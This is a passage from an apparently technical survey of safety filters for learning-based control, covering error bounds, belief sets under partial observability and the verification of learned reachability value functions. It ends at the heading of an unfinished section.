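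It is hard to know which contour of V to trust. Akametalu and colleagues have the vehicle keep measuring the model's error and compare it with the interval D(x). Their reliability margin is 1 if the error is at the centre of the interval, 0 at its edge and negative outside. When the margin falls to a threshold (0.1 in one of their flight tests), the vehicle raises the lowest value of V it will accept to the current value of V. From then on, it takes the safest action whenever V drops to that level. They prove that this works if the margin is still positive when the vehicle raises the level and D is correct along some contour between zero and the value of V at that moment.

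That last condition covers states the vehicle may never have visited, so the vehicle's measurements can't confirm that the condition holds. A driver who discovers the oil only by driving onto it has no guarantee, because every contour below V = 5 runs through the oil.

In one test, Akametalu and colleagues gave a quadrotor an initial bound one-tenth the size of one that had proved adequate. With an ordinary safety filter, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With the check, it detected the problem at once and kept retreating to states with higher V until it could compute a new bound and resume flight. The measured error was outside D from the beginning, so the theorem didn't apply, but the retreat still prevented a crash.

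*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) replaces the margin with a probability. In the flights, the vehicle computed the probability that D was right in its current state, and the safe action took over when this probability fell too low. This guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at that moment. Ideally, the vehicle would compute the probability that D is right along a whole contour, given all the data so far, but this involves many states at once, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25.

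One quadrotor started in mid-air with a completely untrained controller, so it immediately fell. The filter, using a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² on the model's error, applied full thrust near the floor. After about a minute, the controller could roughly follow its target path, and the quadrotor had never crashed. In a second flight, the quadrotor learned a new bound from only ten seconds of data, and the resulting safe set was too large. The check kept the quadrotor away from the floor until it had collected enough data for a better bound.

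In the third test, a fan that was not in the model blew air at a lighter quadrotor. The quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly without the check, but with the check it detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the airflow. These results suggest that the check is a good heuristic even where the proof gives little or no protection, although the models had only two or three state variables.

### A constant nobody knows

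A proof of safety needs an error bound that covers every relevant state at once. A bound that holds with 95% probability in each state separately is weaker. If the errors in 20 states were independent, the chance that all 20 were within their bounds would be only 36%.

Theorems about Gaussian processes provide such bounds. They replace m with a larger multiple β, chosen so that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is within βσ(x) of μ(x) in every state. In *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels*, Devonport, Yin and Arcak (2020) use one of these theorems to find a controller and a region from which it brings the system back to rest. The controller and region must work for every error within the bound, so with probability at least 1 − δ the controller brings the real system back to rest from every state in the region.

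The theorem they use sets

β² = 2B² + 300 G ln³(N/δ),

where N is the number of measurements and G is the most information that N measurements could provide about the error. B is the error function's norm, a number that is large if the function takes large values or changes quickly. With 100 measurements and δ = 0.01, β is at least 484 × √G, compared with the 2 or 3 that engineers commonly use. Devonport and colleagues don't evaluate the formula, and simply assume that β stays below some constant.

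Newer theorems give much smaller multiples, but they still require B. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that nobody knows how to obtain B in practice. They study tuning a machine's controller by trial and error, where no trial may perform worse than a set threshold. This problem relies on the same Gaussian-process bounds, though it doesn't involve computing a safe set of states. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of the most popular family of algorithms replaced β with a rule-of-thumb value, such as 2, 3 or 4, and so lost its guarantee.

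To see whether this matters, they ran such an algorithm 10,000 times on a simulated function. With β = 2, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. With a β computed from the function's true norm and δ = 0.01, none did. They then assumed a norm of 2.5, although they had generated such functions with a norm of 10, and 1,338 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. The theorem would allow about 100 such runs if the norm were right.

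There are many formulas for the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues know of none that turns an engineer's knowledge of a machine into an upper bound on it. *PACSBO* (2024) also points out that too small a norm can make the algorithm unsafe and too large a norm makes it overly cautious. A large enough overestimate stops the algorithm from trying anything new, so guessing high doesn't solve the problem. Engineers also have little feel for the norm, so they can't easily tell which guesses are high.

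Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety depends on two other numbers, a bound E on the measurement noise and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the unknown function can change. If a trial at one setting gives a measured performance y, then the performance at a setting a distance r away is at least y − E − Lr. The algorithm tries a new setting only if this lower bound is above the threshold. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the permitted settings, but a bad choice can waste a trial without making it unsafe. The safety guarantee holds with certainty if E and L are right, though Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that the algorithm will explore well.

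The same reasoning can bound a model's error. Suppose a brake test at 20 m/s measures a deceleration of 4.8 m/s², the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 m/s², and deceleration changes by at most 0.03 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. Then, on the same road, deceleration is at least 4.8 − 0.1 − (0.03 × 20) = 4.1 m/s² at every speed from 20 m/s down to a standstill, so one test is enough to justify the lower limit of 4 m/s².

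Someone still has to supply the Lipschitz constant L. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation, and accept that engineers must judge each case separately. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. It instead derives a deliberate overestimate of the norm from the data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. But the 2024 paper gives a reason to be wary of estimating such constants from experiments, since those experiments must already be safe. The two-worlds problem showed that some prior assumption is unavoidable. For a physical machine, a Lipschitz constant seems a better assumption than a norm bound, because an engineer can at least check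 it by reasoning about how quickly braking changes with speed.

### Staying where the model is certain

Another approach is to keep the system out of regions where the model is unreliable. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train several neural networks to predict the next state. They call a state-action pair certain if the networks' predictions for it differ by less than a threshold. The *certain viability kernel* is the set of states from which some policy, with probability at least 1 − δ, keeps the predicted states out of the failure set and uses only certain pairs for the next T steps. If the networks were trained on the braking car only at speeds up to 15 m/s, and their predictions differed by more than the threshold above that speed, a car at 20 m/s would be outside this kernel even with a kilometre of empty road ahead.

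Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts with some data from the real system and a definition of failure. It then repeats four steps:

1. Train the networks on all the data collected so far.
2. Train a safety filter inside the model, where crashes cost nothing.
3. Train the agent with the filter in place, partly in the model and partly on the real system.
4. Add the new real data, which enlarges the certain region and lets the next filter be less strict.

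The filter divides the possible actions in two with a flat boundary and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Another network learns where to put the boundary in each state. It receives a reward for every step the system stays in the certain region and out of the failure set, and a large penalty otherwise. A smaller penalty discourages it from forbidding more actions than necessary. When Eisele and colleagues removed this smaller penalty, the filter still worked well but the agent performed worse.

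Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on two tasks. In the first, which had four state variables, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and had to reach a goal near the physical limits of the track. The second was a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, far too many for a grid. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods, and never more than one per run on the cart. The researchers counted failures only after every method had received an initial batch of data or practice. Dyna-SAuR earned at least as much reward as the other safety methods, though a method with no safety mechanism earned more. On the walker, its performance was good but stopped improving, and the researchers acknowledge that it has difficulty expanding the certain region when there are many state variables.

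These results are impressive for a method that needs neither known dynamics nor an initial safe set, but they don't prove safety, since the filter is itself a trained network. "Certain" means only that the networks' predictions agree, with no stated limit ε on their error, so the predictions can agree and still be wrong. This problem also affects world models with latent states. Eisele and colleagues say that safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate within the certain region.

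### When no action passes the test

A bound on the model's error can be right and still leave the controller with nothing to do. Recall that a barrier function h requires an action for which dh/dt ≥ −κh. If the prediction of dh/dt could be wrong by up to s, a careful filter demands that

predicted dh/dt − s ≥ −κh.

When s is large, there may be no action that passes. The driver with two unlabelled pedals is in this position, because either pedal might be the accelerator.

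Many methods switch to a backup controller at this point. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) considers what to do if there isn't one. Its algorithm chooses the action with the highest predicted dh/dt *plus* s, which would be the safest action if the model's errors were all favourable. If they are, the system moves away from danger. If not, the measurement shows this, and s shrinks for that action and similar ones. The algorithm repeats this until some action passes the careful test.

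The algorithm must find an action that passes the test before the system reaches the edge of the safe set, where h = 0. Given the system's maximum speed, it can compute the shortest time in which h could fall to zero and take all the measurements it needs within that time. Capone and colleagues prove that with enough measurements, some action passes the test before h reaches zero, with probability at least 1 − δ.

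The closer a car is to a wall, the less time its driver has to find out what a pedal does. At 20 m/s, a driver 85 m from the wall can press the wrong pedal for one second and still stop in time. At 45 m, the limit is about 0.12 seconds. A driver who takes longer than that to notice the mistake will hit the wall, but a computer taking thousands of measurements a second could notice it in time to stop.

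Besides fast sensors, the theorem requires the engineer to already have a valid barrier function, with some margin, for a system whose dynamics are unknown. The engineer must also know a bound on the norm of the model's error, so the objection of Fiedler and colleagues applies here too.

Capone and colleagues simulated a car that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. The controller began with ten data points and could take a new measurement every hundred-thousandth of a second. They chose this interval by hand because the theorem can greatly overestimate how many measurements are needed. During the first six seconds or so, there was often no action that passed the test, but h never reached zero. For a simulated quadrotor, this period lasted about two seconds. In further simulations with less frequent measurements, some runs failed, though fewer than when the controller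 chose its test actions at random.

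## What changes when part of the state is hidden?

A controller that uses V(x) or h(x) has to know the current state x. An error bound lets the model be wrong, but it doesn't tell a driver what is round the next bend, or a language-model agent what is in a file it has not opened. If the designer at least knows which variables are hidden and what values they can take, a proof of safety is still possible, but it has to deal with sets of states. (A learned latent state can omit a variable altogether, in which case the designer has no such list.)

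### Safe belief sets

The *belief set* B contains all the states consistent with the observations and actions so far. After each action a, the agent works out where every state in B could lead under every permitted disturbance. It then discards the states that could not have produced the next observation o. For example, a driver in fog, travelling at 20 m/s, knows only that a wall is between 50 and 60 m away. After a second of coasting, the wall is between 30 and 40 m away. If a sensor with a 35 m range detects nothing, the wall must be between 35 and 40 m away. The driver needs 40 m to stop, so by then can't count on stopping before the wall.

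A belief set is safe if it contains no failure state and there is an action after which every observation the agent might receive leads to another safe belief set. The value function changes to match:

V(B) = min{ min over x in B of l(x), max over a of min over o of V(B′) },

where B′ is the belief set that follows from a and o. The agent chooses its action before it learns which state in B is the real one, so the same action has to be safe for all of them. It can respond to o only on the next step. Otherwise the safety proof and the removal algorithm carry over from the visible case, with belief sets in place of states.

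A designer can model an unknown constant, such as the weight of a load, as a hidden state variable that never changes. This requires less caution than treating the constant as a disturbance.

### A fork in the road

A car approaching a fork at 20 m/s is 30 m away, too close to stop in time. It can turn into either branch at this speed, but a fallen tree blocks the entrance to one of them, and the driver can't see which.

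The state consists of the car's distance from the fork, its speed and the position of the tree. The car can go right if the tree is on the left, and left if it is on the right, so both states are in the viability kernel. But the driver's belief set contains both states, and neither turn is safe in both, so the belief set is not safe. This is Kosoy's two-worlds problem again, with the unknown in the state instead of the dynamics.

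At 20 m/s, a driver who cannot find out where the tree is must start braking at least 40 m away. Computing one safe set for each position of the tree and allowing the car to be wherever the two sets overlap is dangerous, because the overlap is too large. At this speed it includes every distance down to zero, so a filter based on it would let the car reach the fork at full speed with no safe action left.

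Now suppose a camera at the fork can send the driver a picture one second after a request. At 30 m from the fork, the driver requests a picture and brakes. One second later, the car has travelled 17.5 m and slowed to 15 m/s. The picture has reduced the belief set to a single state, and the driver takes the open branch. The original belief set is therefore safe, as is every belief set like it at 17.5 m or more from the fork.

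Requesting the picture moves neither the car nor the tree, so a value function over states gives braking the same value with or without a request, and a filter built on it would never require one. V(B) gives the two options different values, and a filter built on V(B) would request the picture if the driver had not done so by 17.5 m.

The example reflects two general rules, which Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) prove for systems with finitely many states in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*. Any non-empty subset of a safe belief set is also safe, because ruling out possible states cannot make a safe policy unsafe. But the union of two safe belief sets is guaranteed to be safe only if the same policy is safe for both.

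### Control as a game against Nature

*On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) describes control under uncertainty as a game. The controller picks the actions, and an opponent called Nature picks the disturbances and measurement errors from known, bounded sets with no assigned probabilities. If the controller sees the state exactly, the solution amounts to running the removal algorithm for a fixed number of steps.

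One condition for noisy measurements is sufficient but not necessary, and applies only to linear systems. An estimator tracks an ellipsoid that must contain the true state. The designer shrinks the permitted region by the size of the ellipsoid, then keeps the ellipsoid's centre inside the smaller region. Similarly, a driver whose range sensor can be wrong by up to 5 m will not touch the wall if the reading stays above 5 m.

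Bertsekas and Rhodes say that an exact solution exists in principle but seems to involve all the complexities of *dual control*, where an action both moves the system and affects what the controller learns. Their method fixes the largest possible ellipsoid in advance, whatever the controller does. This makes it practical, but because it ignores how actions affect what the controller learns, it could never show that a driver should ask for a picture.

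A controller that bases each action on everything it has seen and done needs a record that grows without limit. *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1973) describes a worst-case counterpart to the sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant. For safety, the belief set is such a summary. Two histories that end in the same belief set leave the same futures possible, so a plan that is safe after one is safe after the other. *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (Baras and Patel, 1998) later used a similar summary to separate estimation from control in nonlinear systems, and outlined how one might use it to construct safe sets.

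### Why certainty is easier to compute than 99%

A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty belief sets. Ten states give 1,023 and a hundred give about 10³⁰. For the race-track vehicle's grid, the number has about 48 million digits.

The standard model for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It usually has finitely many states, and each action leads to a next state and an observation with known probabilities. The agent's *belief* is its probability distribution over the states. The belief set, also called the belief's support, contains the states with non-zero probability under that belief.

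*Almost-sure safety* means that some policy avoids failure forever with probability 1. With finitely many states, this is the same as worst-case safety, because any possible failure happens after finitely many steps and so has a positive probability. Only the belief set matters, and there are finitely many belief sets, so an algorithm can always determine whether such a policy exists. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) gives the complexity of this problem as EXPTIME-complete, which means that the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the size of the model in the worst case. The policy may also need exponential memory, although it needs none when the state is visible.

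Whether a policy can avoid failure with a probability of at least 99% is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every POMDP, even though 99% demands less than certainty. No algorithm can even approximate the best achievable probability in general. If the state is visible, an algorithm can compute this probability in polynomial time. Restricting the controller to a finite memory doesn't help, according to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013). A fixed time limit does help, because there are then only finitely many plans to compare.

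An example from Chatterjee and colleagues shows why belief sets are not enough once probabilities matter. In a version of it, a machine leaves the factory either sound or faulty. A sound machine never fails, and a faulty one has some chance of failing each day. As long as the machine keeps running, the owner's belief set contains both possibilities. In a model that tracks only belief sets, the machine has a chance of moving to "failed" every day, so it is certain to fail eventually. But if half the machines are sound, at least half never fail.

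These negative results are for POMDPs in general, and some restricted kinds are easier. In *Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) study systems in which every visit to a state has some chance of revealing that state exactly to the controller. A robot that sometimes gets a perfect position fix is an example. They prove that for such systems an algorithm can approximate the best achievable probability to any desired accuracy in exponential time, and that if policies can get arbitrarily close to probability 1, some policy achieves it. The chance of revealing the state can be small, but it must exist in every state, including the dangerous ones. The driver at the fork would need some chance of seeing the tree at every step without asking.

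### Winning regions

EXPTIME-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Junges and colleagues look for a *winning region*, a set of belief sets from which some policy reaches a goal with probability 1 and never enters the failure set. For safety alone, each belief set in the region just needs an action that always leads to a belief set in the region.

Their algorithm does not go through the belief sets one by one. It works as follows:

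1. Ask a logic solver for a simple policy that succeeds from some belief set not yet in the region.
2. Add the belief sets from which this policy succeeds.
3. Allow later policies to switch to this one on reaching any of them.
4. Repeat until the solver finds nothing new.

The region starts small and grows, so an engineer can stop at any time and still have a conservative approximation, unlike with the removal algorithm. However, the solver may run out of simple policies before the region reaches its full size.

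In the problem with the most belief sets, a robot collects rocks, some of them dangerous. The robot can find out for certain whether a rock is dangerous only by sampling it from the next square, so staying safe includes checking rocks before collecting them. This model had 816 states and 7.7 × 10²⁵ belief sets, and the incremental algorithm took 753 seconds on one core of a laptop. Junges and colleagues also tried a standard model checker on a compact description of all the belief sets. It finished 3 of 12 problems within its limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB, whereas the incremental algorithm finished all 12.

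The finished region works as a safety filter for a learning agent. The designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The model must have finitely many states and include every possible transition, because a missing one could lead straight to failure. The method therefore suits a grid world or a communication protocol better than a car.

### Sensors with a bounded error

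For continuous systems, engineers often estimate the state and then allow for the error in the estimate. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, do this for a controller that sees through a camera. A learned function turns each image into an estimate of the state, and the distance between the estimate and the true state is at most e. The barrier condition, computed at the estimate, becomes

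predicted dh/dt − e × (L₁ + L₂ × |a|) ≥ −κh,

where |a| is the size of the action. The Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂ limit how much an error in the estimate can affect the condition. The second term makes large actions costly, because a strong push in the wrong state can do more harm.

Suppose the braking car knows its speed exactly but its range sensor can be wrong by up to 5 m. With h = d − v²/10, the distance affects only the right-hand side, so L₁ = κ and L₂ = 0. At 20 m/s, with a reading of 50 m and κ = 1 per second, the car must brake at 3.75 m/s² or more, compared with 2.5 m/s² for a perfect sensor. At a reading of 45 m, it must brake fully. For this car, the rule is the same as assuming that the wall is 5 m closer than the reading.

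Dean and colleagues assume that each image determines the state uniquely, so no part of the state is hidden and errors come only from the learned function. The fork violates this assumption because the driver sees the same thing wherever the tree is. Dean and colleagues also need a bound on the error at every point of the safe set, and they acknowledge that machine learning usually bounds the average error. They propose collecting enough training images near every state, with more where the condition leaves less room for error.

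They tested the method on a simulated Segway with 800 labelled training images and an assumed error bound of 0.2. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it with the robust one. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly over the assumed bound, so the run did not quite meet the theorem's conditions. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from sampled points, which can miss the steepest places.

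### Barrier functions on beliefs

A hard bound on sensor error is often unrealistic. Many robots use a Kalman filter, which describes the belief as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, define the barrier function on this belief. If a drone must stay to the left of a wall at position 2 with 90% probability, the function is

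h = 2 − μ − 1.28σ.

A drone has to keep further from a wall when its position is less certain. In one flight, the drone could measure only its velocity, so the uncertainty about its position kept growing and it moved gradually towards the middle of the permitted region.

Between measurements, the belief changes smoothly and the barrier condition keeps h non-negative. A new measurement makes the belief jump, and the controller cannot control where it lands. In one worked example with a 99% safety requirement, a belief at the edge of the safe set has a 9% chance of leaving it at the next measurement. Vahs and colleagues therefore add a margin to make jumps out of the safe set unlikely. In 100 simulated runs past an obstacle, their method had one collision without the margin and none with it, and two earlier methods had three each. These numbers are too small to show much difference in collision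 rates.

The guarantee covers each moment separately, so it implies little about a whole run. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, extend it to a whole run without assuming that the belief is a bell curve. They represent the belief by thousands of *particles*, each one possible state, and record the smallest margin each particle has had since the last measurement. They then apply conformal prediction, a method that turns a sample of errors into a bound with a stated coverage rate of 1 − α. With 999 particles and α = 0.01, the filter must find one action that satisfies the barrier condition for the 990 particles with the best records. If the filter can always find such an action, the true state stays safe until the next measurement with at least 99% probability.

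Over M measurements, the guarantee falls to (1 − α)^M. At five measurements a second, as in one of their simulations, α = 0.01 guarantees only about a 5% chance of getting through a minute safely. Raising that to 99% requires an α of about 1 in 30,000, and at least about 30,000 particles. (The paper's formula for choosing α contains a slip. It would give 1.5% here, which guarantees only a 1% chance of a safe minute.)

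The theorem also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which is only approximately true for a finite number of particles. It further assumes that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. The 2023 paper put the chance of this happening at up to 9% in its example. Vahs and colleagues say they did not observe it in their simulations or experiments.

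A second controller, trained with reinforcement learning, gathers information to shrink the region that probably contains the true state. On a space-robotics test platform, a robot that could locate itself only by bumping into walls used this controller to find its position and then reach its goal. The system ran in real time with beliefs represented by more than 10,000 numbers, and Vahs and colleagues report that it was safer and succeeded more often than leading POMDP planners.

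But the safety filter makes the final choice of action, and it does not choose actions to gather information. At the fork, half the particles might have the tree on the left and half on the right. When the car gets close, no single action passes the test for 99% of them, so the theorem no longer applies. The information-gathering controller may have requested the picture in time, but this is not guaranteed. A safe set computed from V(B) would account for the option of requesting the picture, but V(B) is impossible to compute for beliefs of this size.

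### Worst case or probability

Suppose the driver learns there is a 99.9% chance that the tree is on the left. Going right satisfies a 99% safety requirement without the camera, but not a worst-case requirement, because the tree could still be on the right. If the driver meets a hundred such forks, each with an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one crash is about 9.5%. A probabilistic requirement should therefore apply to the whole period of use.

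The worst-case reading needs no probabilities, but a single far-fetched possibility can make it useless. Suppose the driver adds the possibility that trees block both branches. A car 30 m from the fork can no longer rely on the picture to avoid a crash, because the picture might show that both branches are blocked. The safe distance goes back up to 40 m, however unlikely the second tree is.

The particle filter combines the two readings by ignoring a fraction α of the possibilities and guarding against the worst case among the rest. This seems a sensible compromise if the engineer can justify the probabilities and sets α for the whole mission. If nobody knows how often trees fall, it is better to keep both possibilities in the belief set and pay for the camera.

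## What does a learned safety value function certify?

Grids become impractical beyond about six state variables, so engineers train a neural network to approximate V instead. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) used a network with about 530,000 weights for a car with three state variables. Six more state variables would add only about 3,000 weights, while a grid with 50 points per dimension would grow from 125,000 points to about 2 × 10¹⁵. A complicated V may still need a larger network or longer training, but network size and training time depend on how complicated V is, not on the resolution of a grid.

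The proof that states with V ≥ 0 are safe requires V to satisfy its equation in every state. Training enforces the equation only approximately, and only in the states it samples. A trained network therefore does not by itself prove that those states are safe, and what it certifies depends on how someone checks it afterwards.

### Training by reinforcement learning

One could start with a guess for V and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the safety Bellman equation. But that equation has many solutions, including useless ones, so the result depends on the guess. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, therefore used a discounted version:

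V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }.

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, each update shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses at the value function to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates bring every initial guess to the same solution. Updates without the discount lack this property, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding the discount.

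To train the network, the system takes an action in state x and reaches a next state x′. The training target for V(x) is (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{l(x), V(x′)}, where V(x′) is the network's current estimate. A second network usually learns which action has the highest value and becomes the fallback policy. The method needs only samples of what happens next, so nobody has to write down f. Because it needs many samples, including many crashes, most training takes place in a simulator or a learned model.

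Fisac and colleagues checked the method against exact solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

### How discounting hides a crash

Suppose the margin is 10 now and will be −1 at every later step, whatever the controller does. Failure is then unavoidable, and the state's true value is −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1, which wrongly indicates that the state is safe. Raising γ to 0.99 changes the value to −0.89, which correctly indicates that it is unsafe.

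With a larger γ, the problem still occurs, but only for failures further in the future. If the margin stays at 10 for n steps before falling to −1, the discounted value is 10 − 11γⁿ, which is positive once n is large enough.

| γ | Value one step before failure | Shortest delay at which the doomed state reads as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 step |
| 0.99 | −0.89 | 10 steps |
| 0.999 | −0.989 | 96 steps |
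| 0.9999 | −0.9989 | 954 steps |

A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 96 steps in under ten seconds. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues, so a state that inevitably leads to a crash is rated safer because the episode might end first.

The error can only make states look safer than they are, because the true V is never larger than l and mixing in some of l can only raise it. Every safe state is still classified as safe, but so may be some states from which failure is unavoidable. A conservative approximation may only err by classifying safe states as unsafe. The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, but the updates then converge more slowly, and training has to stop at some γ below 1. In a baseline that Chen and colleagues tested, γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99.

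Later work changes the equation instead. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply the margin at step t by γᵗ before taking the minimum over time. Applied to avoiding failure, with one step per update, this gives

V(x) = min{ l(x), γ max over a of V(f(x, a)) }.

Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so a doomed state has a negative value for every γ, but that value can be tiny. In the example, the value n steps before failure is −γⁿ, so with γ = 0.99, a failure 500 steps away gives about −0.007, which a small fitting error could turn positive. Over an unlimited horizon, every safe state has a value of exactly zero, because γᵗ shrinks even a large margin toward zero as t grows. The function then separates safe from doomed states but no longer gives the size of the margin.

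Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, avoid this by requiring the system to reach a target. For safety, the target can be a known refuge, such as the set of states where the car has stopped short of the wall. If q(x) is positive inside the refuge and nowhere else, the equation is

V(x) = min{ l(x), max{ q(x), γ max over a of V(f(x, a)) } }.

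For every γ between 0 and 1, V is positive in exactly the states from which the system can reach the refuge without failing on the way. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves a similar result for continuous time. The designer has to know a refuge in advance. A state from which the system can survive only by moving forever doesn't count as safe unless the refuge includes that motion.

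Chen and colleagues keep the original margin but look further ahead, training on the smallest margin over a random number of future steps (100 on average in their main setting, λ = 0.99). The target sometimes also includes the network's estimate for the last state, but less often when the look-ahead is long. This keeps the updates stable, while raising λ towards 1 brings the solution closer to the undiscounted value. With γ, one number controls both stability and accuracy. The method was more accurate than one-step training on simulated and real humanoid robots, but it learns how safe a given policy is, not how safe the best policy would be. For any λ below 1, it can still miss a crash beyond the look-ahead.

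None of these results guarantees that training a network converges. El-Hajj and colleagues point out that their proof covers exact updates, and that fitting a network after each update may undo the convergence. In their tests, the learned function closely matched a reference solution, but the systems had only two or three state variables.

### Fitting the differential equation

Bansal and Tomlin's *DeepReach* (2020) needs no discount because it works with a fixed time horizon T. The network takes a state and a time as inputs, and training pushes it to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

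min{ ∂V/∂t + max over a of ∇V · f(x, a), l(x) − V } = 0,

with V = l at time T. The first term is the rate at which V changes as the system moves under the best action, and it is zero if the worst moment is still to come. The second is the gap between the present margin and V, and it is zero if the worst moment is now.

Training penalises violations of this equation at sampled states and times. This requires a formula for f but no simulation of long trajectories. When only a simulator or a world model is available, reinforcement learning is the natural choice. DeepReach also doesn't cover what happens after T.

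### Why a small average error proves nothing

Suppose a network has learned to approximate V = d − v²/10 for the braking car. Its output is exact at speeds up to 19.9 m/s but one metre too high between 19.9 and 20 m/s. If test speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 20 m/s, the average error is 5 millimetres.

Suppose the car cruises at 20 m/s and the safety filter brakes only when the learned V reaches zero. That happens 39 m from the wall, but the car needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 3 m/s every time. By contrast, a network that returned exactly twice the true V would have a large average error, but its safe set would be exactly right. Safety depends on the sign of the learned V near the boundary, because the filter lets the planner take the system there.

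The fallback policy can choose an unsafe action even where V has the correct sign, because a safe and an unsafe action can have nearly the same learned value. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) therefore treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" and use a supervisory controller to oversee it. Such a supervisor can simulate the fallback before allowing an action, so an accurate dynamics model matters more than an accurate V.

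### Checking the fallback in simulation

Lin and Bansal also test the policy instead of the value. If the learned policy keeps the system safe from x until time T, then x is safe until T, whatever the network's value there. Let c be the highest learned value of any state from which the policy fails. Every state with a learned value above c is then safe under that policy. Finding c exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so Lin and Bansal estimate it by *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with a condition on a random sample:

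1. Draw N random states with learned values above the current c, starting with no lower limit.
2. Simulate the learned policy from each of them.
3. If any run fails, raise c to the highest learned value among the failures and draw again.
4. Stop when a whole batch has no failures.

The procedure still converged in four rounds when the network for the three-variable car was deliberately undertrained. It raised the threshold from 0 to about 0.37, removing part of the learned safe set to obtain a guarantee.

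If more than 0.1% of the states in the set led to failure, the chance of drawing N independent states without a failure would be less than 0.999ᴺ. For N = 13,809, this is just under one in a million. So if about 13,800 independent samples produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.1% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. The 2022 paper uses a looser formula that would require about 29,600 samples for the same guarantee. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many samples, but raising the confidence takes relatively few more.

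In complicated systems, a few failures may force the threshold so high that little of the set remains. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow for k failures. The bound p on the failure rate then holds with confidence 1 − δ if

sum from i = 0 to k of (N choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ.

In a system with nine state variables, where three cars must not collide, lowering the required safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified set by about 45%.

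Lin and Bansal also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, giving most weight to states whose safety it had overestimated. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, the original network had no certifiable safe set at the 99.99% level. After retraining, the certified set had a volume of 0.19, compared with about 0.35 for the sets in the easier landing task. Using failed tests as training data seems well worthwhile, as long as the final test uses new samples.

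### What the sample bound leaves out

The 0.1% bound applies to the distribution from which the engineer drew the test states. The earlier network is wrong between 19.9 and 20 m/s. If the engineer draws test states evenly from its safe set, with distances up to 100 m, only about one in 17,000 is mislabelled, so 13,809 samples have a 45% chance of including no mislabelled states. The network would then pass, and the bound would be correct, since far fewer than 0.1% of the states lead to failure. But a car that cruises at 20 m/s passes through the mislabelled states on every approach to a wall and crashes every time.

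A planner that gains from driving fast or close to obstacles makes this worse, because it will steer towards the edge of the learned set. A better test would draw states from runs with the planner and filter in place. Even then, the bound holds only for that planner, so an engineer who retrains it has to test again.

The simulations also have to be accurate. Lin and Bansal test their method with known dynamics and no disturbances, and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Adding random disturbances, such as wind gusts, to the simulator would not be enough, because a robust safe set has to withstand the worst permitted sequence of disturbances, which a random simulation is unlikely to produce.

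### Conformal prediction

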